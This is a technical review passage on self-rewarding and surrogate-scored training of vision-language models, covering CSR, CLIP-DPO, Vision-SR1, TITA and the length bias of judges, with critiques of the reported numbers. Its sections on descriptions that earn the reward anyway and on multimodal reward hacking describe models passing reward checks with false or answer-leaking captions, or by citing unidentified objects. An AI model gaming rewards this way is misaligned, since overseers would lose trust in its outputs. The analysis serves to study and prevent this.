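$$\text{IB} = \text{Acc}_{\text{more informative answer is better}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{less informative answer is better}}$$

where Acc is the share of pairs in which the judge agrees with the human choice. For GPT-4o it is 85.3 − 26.3 = 59.0 points. Part of such a difference could arise because a detailed but wrong answer is harder to catch. But difficulty alone would push a judge toward 50%, the score of a coin toss, and GPT-4o fell far below that. Its overall accuracy looks acceptable only because the more informative answer was the worse one in just 32% of pairs. When the researchers raised this share to half, the judges' accuracy dropped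 to around 55%.

Informative answers are usually longer, so a preference for length could explain the result. Zou and colleagues tested this by keeping only pairs of nearly equal length. GPT-4o's bias fell to 44.6 points, so length does not explain most of the bias.

The proposed remedy, BIRCH, has the judge correct both answers against the image before choosing. For example, the judge replaces "Boeing 747" with "a commercial airliner" if the image doesn't show which model the plane is. It then merges the corrected answers into one text and compares the original answers with that text. In a simpler version, the judge answers the question itself and uses its answer as the standard. This made some judges slightly more accurate, but it made others, including GPT-4o, less accurate because they penalized true details that their own answers omitted, such as the position of a sign.

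| How GPT-4o judges | All pairs | More informative answer is better | Less informative answer is better | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 66.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 |
| Against its own answer | 65.1 | 80.7 | 31.8 | 48.9 |
| BIRCH | 75.8 | 90.1 | 45.3 | 44.8 |

BIRCH is an improvement, but GPT-4o still does worse than chance when the less informative answer is right. The method also roughly doubles the time per judgment. Weak models benefit less because they write worse corrections. LLaVA-1.5-13B, for example, improved only from 56.2% to 59.5%.

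*MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) uses a related method in which a judge describes the images, lists the claims in each answer, and checks the claims against its description before giving a score. Without any training, this sequence raised accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on judgments of edited images and from 53.4% to 55.1% on visual reasoning. Giving the judge a blank grey square or images from other examples reduced its accuracy to near chance.

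These results cast doubt on SIMA's judge in particular. LLaVA-1.5-13B agreed with people on only 56.2% of Zou and colleagues' pairs, while the smaller version used in SIMA reached 89.8% on different pairs. Zou and colleagues' pairs are probably harder, but the reference answer in SIMA's prompt likely explains much of the gap. RLAIF-V is less vulnerable to a judge's preference for richer answers, because its judge answers a yes-or-no question about a single claim, and extra claims can only lower an answer's score.

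### Vision-SR1: answering with the image removed

*Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has the model describe the image, then tests whether the question can be answered from the description without the image, rather than asking for an opinion about an answer. Each training question goes through the model twice.

1. With the image and the question q, the model writes a description c, a chain of reasoning and an answer. It earns a reward if the answer matches the answer key, a*.
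2. With only q and c, the same model reasons again and gives a new answer, â. It earns a visual reward of 1 if â = a* and 0 otherwise.

Both passes also include a small bonus for following the required format. The model judges itself only in the sense that it reads its own description. Both rewards depend on a*, so Vision-SR1 needs labelled questions, and Li and colleagues collected about 47,000 from 24 datasets. The descriptions need no human or machine labels. The second pass requires no extra model, but it raised training time from 10.5 to 13 hours in their example.

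On the seven main benchmarks, which cover visual knowledge, mathematics and hallucination, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 41.5 before training and 52.2 after training with Vision-SR1. A control version that wrote the same kind of description but was rewarded only for format and the final answer averaged 50.3, so most of the gain came from ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer key. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 35.5 before training, 47.6 with the control training and 48.8 with Vision-SR1.

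The larger model's 1.9-point gain with the self-reward is also uneven across benchmarks. More than half of it comes from VisNumBench, a test of estimating numbers and quantities, where the score rose from 35.7 to 43.5. On MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level knowledge, the control scored higher, 42.8 to 40.7. The control lacked Vision-SR1's separate treatment of the two rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the self-reward.

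Li and colleagues compute a separate advantage for each pass, as in GRPO, and weight the two equally in the loss. In their formulas, the advantage from the second pass applies to the tokens the model writes in that pass, which are the reasoning and the answer. The description is already part of the input. If the code follows the formulas, the visual reward trains the model to reason from a description more directly than it trains the model to write a better one. The results on text-only questions are consistent with this. The 7B model trained with Vision-SR1 scored 56.1 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro and 70.8 on the mathematics test MATH-500, compared with 53.4 and 68.2 when trained on answer rewards alone.

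### Descriptions that earn the reward anyway

With the image removed, the description has to carry information. A judge that ignores the picture can still give a fluent answer a high score, but the model usually can't work out from a vague description how many people are in a photograph. The answer key, which the model can't influence, determines whether the description contained the right information.

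A description can pass this test and still be false. Suppose three women and a man are drinking coffee at a table, and the question is how many people are sitting there. The description "two men and two women are playing cards" leads to the answer "four" and earns the full reward. Only errors that change the answer reduce the reward. The model cannot detect the others in the second pass because it doesn't have the picture. Models have trouble even with the picture. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) supplied false captions alongside images and found that most failures came from accepting the caption as true.

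The description can also state the answer. Vision-SR1 prompts the model for a description detailed enough to lead to the correct answer, and "there are four people, so the answer is four" satisfies that prompt. *Seeing with You* (2026), which trains a model with a similar reward, treats this shortcut as a key failure and uses a separate language model to withhold the reward when a caption reveals the answer. Some questions need no description because their wording or answer options make the right choice easy to guess. *CapRL* (2025) trained a captioning model by having a language model answer questions from its captions. Leaving in easily guessed questions made the results 1.1% worse on average than filtering them out, since poor captions could then receive as much reward as good ones.

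Li and colleagues tried to measure such shortcuts with a language shortcut rate, the share of all cases in which the model answers correctly but Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, cannot reach the correct answer from the description. They report that the self-reward lowered this rate from 10.4% to 9.4% for the smaller model and from 10.1% to 9.8% for the larger. But the rates they list for the larger model on the seven benchmarks average 8.7% with or without the self-reward. The measure also has the same weakness as the reward, because the example of the card players at the coffee table would pass it. They caution that some gains in mathematics may come from better use of language shortcuts.

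Models can also be rewarded directly for citing visual evidence, but the result depends on how that evidence is checked and by which model. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models of 2 to 32 billion parameters with several rewards and used a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, to identify answers that exploited the reward without doing the task. On questions that a model should either answer or refuse for safety reasons, 25.5% of the smallest model's answers did this when the reward was based on reference answers. Adding a keyword check for visual evidence raised the share to 27.7%. On ambiguous questions, it rose from 30.6% to 36.7%, because the model could earn the bonus by mentioning objects it had not identified. Checking meaning instead of keywords reduced the problem on questions about charts, but this check also relied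 on Qwen3-VL-235B.

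## Using CLIP to check answers against the image: CSR and CLIP-DPO

A large model's answers can be scored by a surrogate model, a separate and usually much smaller model that is less likely to share the large model's mistakes. CLIP is a natural choice because it is free, fast, and trained only to match images with text. It also doesn't generate text, so it lacks the tendency to complete sentences in familiar ways.

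### How CLIP scores a sentence

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a single vector, and CLIP compares the two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here u is the image's vector, v is the text's vector, u·v is their dot product, and ‖u‖ and ‖v‖ are their lengths. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Training CLIP on hundreds of millions of captioned images raised the cosine between each image and its own caption and lowered it between the image and other captions. The CLIP score is usually this cosine multiplied by 100.

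Even text that matches an image well gets a CLIP score far below 100. *CLIP-DPO* (Ouali, Bulat and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a photograph of a market. The question "What is the central focus of the image?" scores 15.0, because it would suit any picture. "What type of market is depicted in the image?" scores 26.7, and adding the answer, a fruit and vegetable market, raises the score to 29.1. Images of text also score higher than images of people, objects or scenes. A CLIP score therefore means little by itself, but it can be used to rank two sentences about the same picture.

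### CSR: scoring each sentence as the model writes it

Calibrated Self-Rewarding (CSR) supplements a model's own assessment of its answers by using CLIP to check them against the image. *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (Zhou, Fan and colleagues, 2024) applies it mainly to LLaVA-1.5, in five steps.

1. The model receives an image and a prompt and proposes several candidates for the first sentence.
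2. A program gives each candidate a reward that combines the model's own probability for the sentence with the CLIP score.
3. The program keeps the candidates with the highest and the lowest rewards, and the model continues each of them with new candidates. This is a sentence-level beam search. An ordinary beam search would keep only the best candidates, but CSR also needs bad answers.
4. When the answers are complete, the program adds up the rewards of their sentences. The answer with the highest total becomes the preferred one and the answer with the lowest total the rejected one.
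5. DPO trains the model on these pairs. The updated model then writes new answers and serves as the reference model for the next round.

Three rounds use the same 13,000 or so images and prompts from LLaVA's instruction data. The fine-tuning takes about 3.5 hours on one GPU for the 7-billion-parameter model. The reward for a sentence s is

$$R(s) = \lambda R_I(s) + (1-\lambda) R_T(s)$$

$$R_T(s) = \prod_{o=1}^{N} P(r_o \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{o-1}), \qquad R_I(s) = \max\big(100\cos(F_I(x_v), F_T(s)),\, 0\big)$$

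In these formulas, x is the image and prompt, r_o is the o-th of the sentence's N tokens, x_v is the image alone, and F_I and F_T are CLIP's two encoders. Zhou and colleagues set λ to 0.9. R_T, which they call an instruction-following score, measures only the probability the model assigns to the sentence. It also favours short sentences, because each added token multiplies the score by a probability of at most 1.

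Suppose a model has two candidate sentences, each eight tokens long, for a photograph of a blue and white bus on an empty street. One correctly gives the colours of the bus. The other says that several people are waiting nearby, which is false but common in descriptions of buses. If the tokens typically have a probability of 0.61 in the true sentence and 0.73 in the false one, R_T is about 0.61⁸ ≈ 0.02 for the true sentence and 0.73⁸ ≈ 0.08 for the false one. Suppose also that CLIP scores the true sentence slightly higher.

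| Candidate | R_I | R_T | R as printed | R with R_I divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours of the bus (true) | 29.0 | 0.02 | 26.102 | 0.2630 |
| People waiting nearby (false) | 28.5 | 0.08 | 25.658 | 0.2645 |

With the formula as printed, the true sentence gets the higher combined score, and R_T makes almost no difference. If both scores run from 0 to 1, the false sentence gets the higher combined score because the model assigns it a higher probability. The scale therefore matters as much as λ.

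### Results on LLaVA-1.5

For comparison, Zhou and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5 by plain self-rewarding. The model wrote two answers to each of the same prompts, then chose the one it judged to be closer to the image and to have fewer errors.

| Model and training | Captions naming an absent object (%) | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | 48.8 | 63.4 | 30.5 | 85.9 |
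| 7B, plain self-rewarding | 24.0 | 61.2 | 31.4 | 86.9 |
| 7B, CSR | 21.0 | 71.1 | 33.9 | 87.0 |
| 13B, untrained | 48.3 | 70.7 | 35.4 | 85.9 |
| 13B, plain self-rewarding | 37.0 | 65.6 | 35.3 | 86.6 |
| 13B, CSR | 28.0 | 74.7 | 37.8 | 87.3 |

Plain self-rewarding accounts for most of the drop in hallucinated objects on the 7B model, and CSR adds only three points to that drop. CSR has a larger advantage on the 13B model and on LLaVA-Bench, where plain self-rewarding made both models worse. The comparison doesn't isolate CLIP's contribution, because CSR also searches through many candidates while the baseline compares two finished answers.

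Caption length explains little of the drop in hallucination. Average caption length fell from 89 to 83 for the 7B model but rose from 90 to 108 for the 13B model, whose error rate still fell. The 13B model's captions may have grown because the rewards are summed. R_I is never negative, so every additional sentence raises an answer's total, whereas in RLAIF-V additional claims could only lower it. Averaging the rewards over sentences would remove the incentive to write longer answers.

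Most of the improvement came in the first round, which cut the share of the 7B model's captions that mentioned an object not in the image to 26.6%. The next two rounds brought it to 23.0% and 21.0%. Two further rounds lowered it to 18.3% but barely changed the other benchmarks. The preferred and rejected answers also became harder to tell apart, as the average difference in their rewards fell from 0.033 in the first round to between 0.025 and 0.027 in later rounds.

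On Vila 7B, another vision-language model, three rounds raised the MM-Vet score from 34.9 to 39.8. The share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image fell only from 31.0% to 28.0%, perhaps because Vila made fewer such mistakes to begin with.

### Where the 7.62% comes from

The abstract reports an average improvement of 7.62%, which is the relative increase in the mean of twelve scores. Before averaging, Zhou and colleagues divide the two scores of MME, a benchmark of perception and cognition, by 16 and 4, and subtract the two CHAIR error rates from 100.

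An earlier version of the paper gives the 7B model an average of 65.96 before CSR and 70.99 after, a rise of 7.6%, which is evidently the headline figure. The later version's ablation lists 66.61 and 72.39, a rise of 8.7%, but applying the stated method to the benchmark scores after three rounds gives 72.09, a rise of 8.2%. These differences are small, and they matter less than which scores are averaged. The two CHAIR rates, which come from the same captions, account for 56% of the gain. Without them, the average rises from 66.3 to 69.2, or 4.4%.

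The ablation results are harder to explain. Training with only the model's own score, R_T, gave an average of 68.46, and training with only the CLIP score gave 67.49. Training with both gave 72.39, a gain of 5.8 points, which is about twice the sum of the separate gains. Plain self-rewarding, averaged the same way, reached 70.3, which is higher than training with either score alone.

If Zhou and colleagues had used the formula as printed, they would almost always have picked the same sentences with the combined score as with CLIP alone. R_T is at most 1 and has a weight of 0.1, so it can reverse CLIP's ranking of two sentences only if their CLIP scores differ by less than about 0.11 points. The appendix gives the weights but mentions no rescaling. However, it lists average rewards of about 0.5 for the preferred answers, while under the printed formula a single sentence with a CLIP score of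 25 would already earn 22.5, so they must have applied some rescaling. Dividing R_I by 100 would not fully explain these averages, because the rewards of several sentences would usually add up to more than 0.5.

Changing λ had a steadier effect. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 40.8% at λ = 0.1 to 28.2% at 0.5 and 21.0% at 0.9, while the overall average rose from 69.3 to 70.8 and then 72.1. The CLIP-only run (λ = 1) scored almost five points lower than the run at 0.9, although the trend suggests it should have done about as well. Either a small contribution from R_T is surprisingly important, or the ablation runs differed in some other way. The evidence for this particular formula is therefore weak, although there is good evidence that CLIP helps.

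### What the theorem assumes

Zhou and colleagues also prove a theorem that an image score can improve self-rewarding. The proof replaces the model and its text with a simple linear system. If x_v stands for the image and x_t for the prompt, the correct answer is V₁\*x_v + V₂\*x_t plus noise, where V₁\* and V₂\* are fixed matrices. The model's answers scatter around V₁x_v + V₂x_t, with matrices of its own. Its score for an answer is the negative squared distance from that centre, instead of a product of probabilities. The answer with the highest combined reward then has the form

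$$y_w = V_1x_v + V_2x_t + c\,U_1U_1^{\top}x_v$$

where U₁U₁ᵀx_v is the part of the image that CLIP captures, and c is zero without the image score and grows with its weight. Training on this answer makes the model depend more on the image. Whether that helps depends on four main assumptions:

- The correct answer depends much more on the image than on the prompt.
- The model's answer depends much more on the prompt than on the image.
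- CLIP recovers the relevant content of images and text, apart from noise.
- Data is unlimited, and training finds the best possible result.

The proof takes the second assumption to its extreme by setting V₁ to zero, so that the model ignores the image entirely. When a model ignores an image that contains the answer, a score based on that image is almost certain to help. Real models do make some use of images, since they score much higher with them than without them, and the theorem doesn't account for CLIP's mistakes.

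The theorem also describes λ = 1 as the case without the image score, but in the formula for R(s), λ = 1 leaves only the image score. The proof swaps the two weights, multiplying the image score by 1 − λ and the model's score by λ. This notation error doesn't invalidate the result. But the theorem shows only that some weight on the image score is better than none, and doesn't support a weight of 0.9.

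### CLIP-DPO: ranking by CLIP alone

CLIP-DPO drops the model's own score and the sentence-by-sentence search. Ouali and colleagues start with the 2.9 million images used to train MobileVLM-v2, a family of small vision-language models. These models describe each image in response to five prompts. Mistral 7B, a text-only model, reads the descriptions and writes two questions per image, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Much of the method then consists of discarding unsuitable data:

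- The program removes some of the images of text, which would otherwise be overrepresented because of their high CLIP scores.
- It drops captions that score below about 28, long captions, and questions that score below about 25.
- It pairs captions of the same image if they are similar in length and their scores differ by more than about 2 points, and keeps the pair with the largest difference.
- For questions, it joins the question and the correct answer into a caption and drops the example if the CLIP score is low.

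This leaves 750,000 pairs, of which 50,000 are questions with answers. CLIP ranks only the captions. For the questions, Mistral 7B has already labeled one answer as correct, and CLIP checks whether that answer fits the image.

Ouali and colleagues trained four models for a single pass over these pairs, with the following results on AMBER. The AMBER score averages a model's accuracy in naming objects and its F1 score on yes-or-no questions. F1 combines precision and recall.

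| Model | AMBER score | Descriptions with a hallucination (%) | Real objects covered (%) | Yes-or-no accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.5 → 89.6 | 36.4 → 16.6 | 51.0 → 47.8 | 72.0 → 77.8 |
| MobileVLM-v2 1.7B | 81.4 → 85.3 | 8.9 → 10.8 | 39.6 → 38.9 | 65.4 → 71.2 |
| MobileVLM-v2 3B | 86.0 → 87.8 | 11.1 → 13.1 | 38.7 → 41.5 | 73.5 → 76.7 |
| MobileVLM-v2 7B | 84.9 → 88.3 | 10.4 → 10.1 | 38.9 → 38.0 | 71.9 → 77.3 |

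All four models got better at yes-or-no questions, but only LLaVA's descriptions clearly improved. LLaVA learned from captions written by MobileVLM-v2 models, although Ouali and colleagues present CLIP-DPO as a way to rank a model's own captions. The MobileVLM-v2 models mentioned fewer objects than LLaVA and hallucinated about a quarter to a third as often, so some of LLaVA's gain may come from adopting their more cautious style. The three MobileVLM-v2 models are a better test of self-alignment because they learned from their own family's captions. Two of them hallucinated slightly more in their descriptions after training.

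Training also made the models better at naming the main object in a picture. In a test on nine datasets, including flowers, pets and cars, MobileVLM-v2 7B improved from 41.6% to 54.5%. SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, matched its free-form answers to the category names. The improvement may be due to CLIP giving higher scores to captions with more specific names. In one published training pair, the preferred caption mentions an Apple computer and a laptop on a desk, while the rejected one mentions a laptop and a desktop computer. Both captions could be true. All four models got worse at reading text. On TextVQA, LLaVA's score fell from 58.2 to 56.4, and the smallest MobileVLM-v2's fell from 52.1 to 47.8.

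The choice of CLIP model mattered. With a large version trained on carefully filtered data, the smallest MobileVLM-v2 rose from 81.4 before training to 85.3 on AMBER. With the older ViT-L/14, it fell to 79.8. SigLIP, which is similar in size to ViT-L/14, gave 85.0, so size can't be the main reason. ViT-L/14 is also the design of the image encoder inside MobileVLM-v2 and LLaVA-1.5, which is consistent with the worry that the scorer and the model share blind spots. Weaker training data for ViT-L/14 could also explain the result. CSR deliberately matched its scorer to LLaVA's encoder and still reduced hallucination, so a shared encoder doesn't make the score useless.

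### What CLIP misses

Before building CLIP-DPO, Ouali and colleagues tested whether CLIP could correct LLaVA's errors. GPT-4 added a false object, attribute or relationship to each of 1,000 good captions. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the false version a higher probability than the original in 61, 76 and 119 cases respectively. CLIP scored the original higher in 83% of the false-object cases, but in only 59% of cases for the type of error it handled worst, where chance would give 50%.

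This test covers only the cases LLaVA got wrong. LLaVA preferred the true caption in about nine out of ten cases, and Ouali and colleagues don't report how often CLIP would have agreed in those. A scorer that fixes most of LLaVA's mistakes could still introduce more mistakes elsewhere. The test probably overstates LLaVA's accuracy too, since an added object makes the caption longer and therefore less probable. Still, the result is a reason to keep the model's own score in the reward, as CSR does.

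CLIP's score hardly changes when a caption contains a small error, which is part of the difficulty. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, compared 22,000 captions with altered copies, with changes such as a different colour, number or spatial word, reordered sentences, or an ending from another caption. The median cosine similarity fell only from 0.303 to 0.294, and the drop was below 0.008 for about three quarters of the pairs. CLIP-DPO requires a difference of about 0.02 on the same scale. The two studies used different versions of CLIP, but a filter like CLIP-DPO's would probably discard most pairs that differ in a single detail.

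CLIP's training helps explain this. The model learns to distinguish a picture's caption from the captions of other pictures. For a photograph of horses by a fence, recognizing the horses and the fence is usually enough. The model seldom has to distinguish two horses from three, or a dog chasing a cat from a cat chasing a dog. In 2023, Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared vision-language models of this kind to bags of words, because they are often insensitive to word order. CSR and CLIP-DPO are therefore most likely to remove invented objects, the errors that CHAIR measures. They protect much less against wrong counts and reversed relationships.

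Long text is a separate problem, because CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens. The captions of Li and colleagues averaged 150 words, and in 43% of the pairs the altered part lay beyond this limit, so the alteration did not change the score. CLIP-DPO avoids the problem by removing long captions. CSR scores one sentence at a time and limits each to 74 new tokens. But a sentence such as "It is parked beside them" names no object for CLIP to match on its own, and a sentence saying that there is a bus on the street can score well even if it repeats an earlier one.

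Scoring one sentence at a time also doesn't account for how a sentence will influence the next ones. *Scaling Inference Time Search with Vision Value Model for Improved Visual* (2025) trains a separate model to estimate this effect. GPT and human evaluators both rated captions chosen with this model above those from a stepwise search guided by CLIP.

### A reward from the model's own hidden states

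Li and colleagues, whose work appeared in October 2026, build a scorer from the vision-language model itself. They freeze Qwen3-VL and read the vectors that one of its intermediate layers produces for an answer. The reward is

$$s_w(x,q,y) = w^{\top}\,\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t\in y} h_t$$

where x is the image, q the prompt and y the answer, h_t is the layer's vector for token t, and |y| is the number of tokens. Only the weights w need training. This linear head has 2,048 parameters for the 2-billion-parameter model.

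Each training pair is a caption and an altered copy of it. If the caption mentions two brown horses beside a red fence, the copy might mention a blue fence. The head learns to score the original higher by minimizing a loss of the form −log σ(β(s⁺ − s⁻)), where s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores of the original and the copy. A program can produce 22,000 pairs in 10 seconds without using a model. No one ranks answers, but the method relies on captions written by people. Li and colleagues also used a labelled benchmark to choose the layer.

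The choice of layer mattered more than any training setting. For the 4B model, an intermediate layer was 5.8 points better than the last one, and for the 8B and 32B models the best layer was twelve below the last. The 32B version matched human preferences on VL-RewardBench 72.4% of the time, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. It was about level with GPT-4o on two other benchmarks, scoring 73.3% against 72.8% and 59.9% against 59.7%. On the second of these, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 64.6% when it judged the answers in words, so the head missed some of the information the model could use. The head is faster, though, because it needs only one pass through the model per answer and generates no text.

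What the head learned depended on how the answers were altered. Li and colleagues trained one head on the changes that lowered the CLIP score most and another on changes that hardly affected it. For the 2B model, the two heads were within a point of each other on one benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations on another. For the 4B model, the head trained on the changes that lowered the score most was better at judging hallucinations, at 76.5% to 72.1%. Using the model's own captions as the worse answers and human captions as the better ones produced a head that scored 36%, below chance, apparently because it had learned to recognize human writing.

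Length biased the scores here too, although the two answers were exactly the same length in two thirds of the pairs. On a set of questions about safety and bias, the 2B head scored 99.8% and the 8B head 18.7%. The 2B head tended to score shorter answers higher, and the 8B head did the opposite.

The heads scored well on benchmarks but were not useful for choosing captions. When the 8B head picked one of 16 captions, its picks named an absent object at least as often as the model's default captions did. Such heads could tell a caption from a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time, but they could not find the most truthful of 16 real captions. Real captions differ in many ways at once, and their errors are ones the model rates as likely.

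Li and colleagues therefore retrained the 2B head on 3,462 pairs of the model's own right and wrong answers. Captions chosen by this head named an absent object 5.1 percentage points less often than the default captions. The head had become more useful for this task, but its accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell to 61.5%. Sorting the answers also required answer keys and lists of the objects in each picture, so this version depends on outside labels. For captions, Li and colleagues used CHAIR both to create the labels and to measure success.

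Finally, they used DPO to train the 2B model on pairs of its own answers. They compared pairs chosen by the 8B head, pairs sorted with outside labels, and pairs whose preferred answer was picked at random.

| Training pairs | Captions naming an absent object (%) | Absent objects among all mentioned (%) | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6 | 8.3 | 245 |
| Chosen by the head | 39.0 | 7.9 | 228 |
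| Sorted with outside labels | 41.4 | 7.3 | 242 |
| Random | 41.2 | 8.2 | 245 |

Random pairs improved the first measure by 3.4 points, compared with 5.6 for the head's pairs, but hardly changed the second. So some of a scorer's apparent benefit can come from DPO itself or from chance variation. CSR's drop of 27.8 points is much too large to dismiss this way, but neither CSR nor CLIP-DPO reports a run with random pairs, which would show how much of their gains depends on CLIP's choices.

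## Steering a large model with a small one: TITA

CSR and CLIP-DPO use a small model to rank answers and then retrain the large one. TITA, the method from the October 2025 paper *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models*, leaves the large model's weights unchanged. A surrogate model, the 1.5-billion-parameter vision-language model TinyLLaVA, runs alongside the large model and influences its choice of every token.

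TITA takes its training loss and decoding rule from *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024), a method for guiding a text model as it generates. Most reward models learn from complete answers and score partial ones inaccurately, so some methods generate a continuation for each candidate token and score that instead. GenARM scores the tokens directly. It took 7.3 seconds to produce 128 tokens, compared with 130.5 seconds for a method that generates continuations on the same hardware.

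### From altered copies to a trained surrogate

1. The large model answers a question about the original picture. This plain answer becomes the rejected one.
2. A program makes altered copies of the picture by cropping it, adding noise, doubling the contrast or lightening the shadows. The large model answers the same question about each copy.
3. The large model receives these answers with a request to fuse them into one comprehensive answer, which becomes the preferred one.
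4. TinyLLaVA trains on the resulting pairs.

In a published example, the merged description of a street includes a red traffic light and a billboard that are missing from the plain description. According to the printed formula, the model receives only the answers when it merges them, not the image, so it can't check the answers against the image. The questions come from TextVQA and OCR-VQA, as in SeVa.

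The surrogate's loss is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_{w,t}\mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \beta \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_{l,t}\mid x, y_{l,<t})\Big)\Big]$$

where π_r is the small model, y_{w,t} is token t of the preferred answer, and y_{w,<t} is everything before that token. This is the DPO loss without the reference model, and the other symbols mean the same as they do there. Xu and colleagues left the reference out so that one trained surrogate could guide many different large models.

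They also prove that any reward r(x, y) can be written as a log-probability without changing how it ranks the answers to x. The proof subtracts log Σ_z exp r(x, z), where z runs over all possible answers, and this amount is the same for every answer to x. TITA's appendix repeats the proof for images. The theorem guarantees that a suitable π_r exists, but a model with 1.5 billion parameters may still fail to learn it from these pairs.

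### Choosing one token

At each step, TITA multiplies the two models' probabilities for the next token:

$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\big(\pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)^{\lambda}$$

Here π_θ is the large model, and λ sets how much the small one counts. Suppose the large model is completing the sentence about the women on the beach, who are in fact playing soccer, and only three words are possible. With λ = 0.6:

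| Next word | Large model | Small model | Small model to the power 0.6 | Product | Rescaled to sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| volleyball | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.320 | 0.192 | 0.41 |
| soccer | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.841 | 0.252 | 0.54 |
| frisbee | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.251 | 0.025 | 0.05 |

TITA picks the word with the highest result, so "soccer" replaces "volleyball". With λ = 0.4, "volleyball" would still have won narrowly.

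The small model has the most influence where the large model's preference is weak. At λ = 0.6, overturning the large model's 2-to-1 preference takes an opposite preference of about 3.2 to 1 from the small model, while overturning a 10-to-1 preference takes about 46 to 1.

### Results and costs

| Large model | MM-Vet | POPE | Captions naming an absent object (%) | Inference time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
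| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.5 → 39.1 | 85.9 → 91.7 | 48.8 → 20.3 | not reported |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 35.4 → 42.3 | 85.9 → 92.6 | 48.3 → 23.5 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61.8 → 65.0 | 91.3 → 96.1 | 37.1 → 10.5 | 1.2 → 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-27.5B | 52.8 → 57.3 | 88.8 → 94.7 | 41.3 → 12.5 | 3.9 → 4.2 |

The two main gains reported in the abstract come from different models, with the 7B model gaining 8.6 points on MM-Vet and the 13B model gaining 6.7 on POPE.

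TITA adds little time per answer. Critic-V, which uses a second model to criticize whole answers, took 23.5 seconds with DeepSeek-VL2, and 16.7% of its captions still mentioned an object that wasn't in the image. Training TinyLLaVA for TITA takes 0.4 hours, compared with 7.5 for SeVa, but that doesn't include the time the large model first needs to answer each question several times and merge the results. After training, both models have to run for every answer, whereas a model trained with SeVa runs alone.

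Some of the comparisons are doubtful. The researchers report that SeVa cut the share of the 7B model's captions that mention an object not in the image from 48.8% to 20.5%, almost the same as TITA's result. Fu and colleagues tested the released SeVa models and found that the share rose. The two teams may have used different prompts or caption lengths, but that probably doesn't explain why one found a large improvement and the other a deterioration. MARINE, another method that guides the model during decoding, did better than TITA on this measure, reducing the 7B model's share to 17.8%.

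The 7B model's MM-Vet score depended heavily on λ, rising from 30.3 at λ = 0 to 39.0 at λ = 0.6 and falling at higher values. The researchers attribute the fall to relying too much on the small model. They mention no separate data for choosing λ, so the MM-Vet gain may be slightly overstated.

### A product, not a ratio

According to the abstract, TITA derives its signal from log-probability ratios between the reward model and the large model, but the decoding rule contains no ratio. With a ratio, the rule would multiply the large model's probability by (π_r/π_θ)^λ. The result would be π_θ^(1−λ) · π_r^λ, whose logarithm is a weighted average of the two models' log-probabilities. A comparison in the appendix gives a weighted average with the weights swapped, so that λ is the large model's weight. Under that formula, only TinyLLaVA would determine the answer at λ = 0. The reported score at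 λ = 0 is 30.3, almost exactly that of unguided LLaVA, which suggests that the researchers used the product in the decoding rule.

The difference matters because a ratio can isolate what training has taught the small model. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses such a ratio for text models. It subtracts a small model's scores before tuning from its scores after tuning, then adds the result to the large model's scores. The subtraction cancels out what the small model had learned before tuning. TITA has no such step, so the small model contributes all its earlier knowledge and tendencies along with what it learned from the pairs. The TITA paper's limitations section nevertheless credits "log-probability ratio calibration" with reducing the reward model's bias.

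Part of TITA's gain may therefore come simply from combining two models. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) averaged the predictions of three small text models without any alignment training. The combination beat the best of the three on five of seven tasks.

This explanation seems most likely for POPE. With questions from the same two collections, SeVa raised the 7B model's POPE score by 0.8 points, while TITA raised it by 5.8. It's hard to see why merged answers about book covers would teach a model so much about whether a photograph contains a chair. TinyLLaVA may provide a second reading of the picture, or be less inclined to answer "yes". Guiding LLaVA with a TinyLLaVA without TITA's training would test this, but the researchers report no such run, nor any score for TinyLLaVA alone.

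That second omission matters because the combined model can perform worse than the small model alone. When Liu and colleagues steered general models of 13 and 70 billion parameters with a 7-billion-parameter code model, the combination performed worse than the code model alone in three of four comparisons.

### Do merged answers win by being longer?

GPT-4o preferred the merged answer to the plain one for 97.3% of TextVQA questions and 85.1% of OCR-VQA questions. It preferred the plain answer for 0.4% and 3.0%, and the rest were ties. The researchers take this as strong evidence for the merged answers, but they didn't control for length. A merger of several answers is nearly always more informative, so it benefits from the bias that Zou and colleagues measured in GPT-4o. Many questions about book covers have a short correct answer, such as the author's name. If the plain answer already gives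 it, a merged answer can add detail but can't be more correct.

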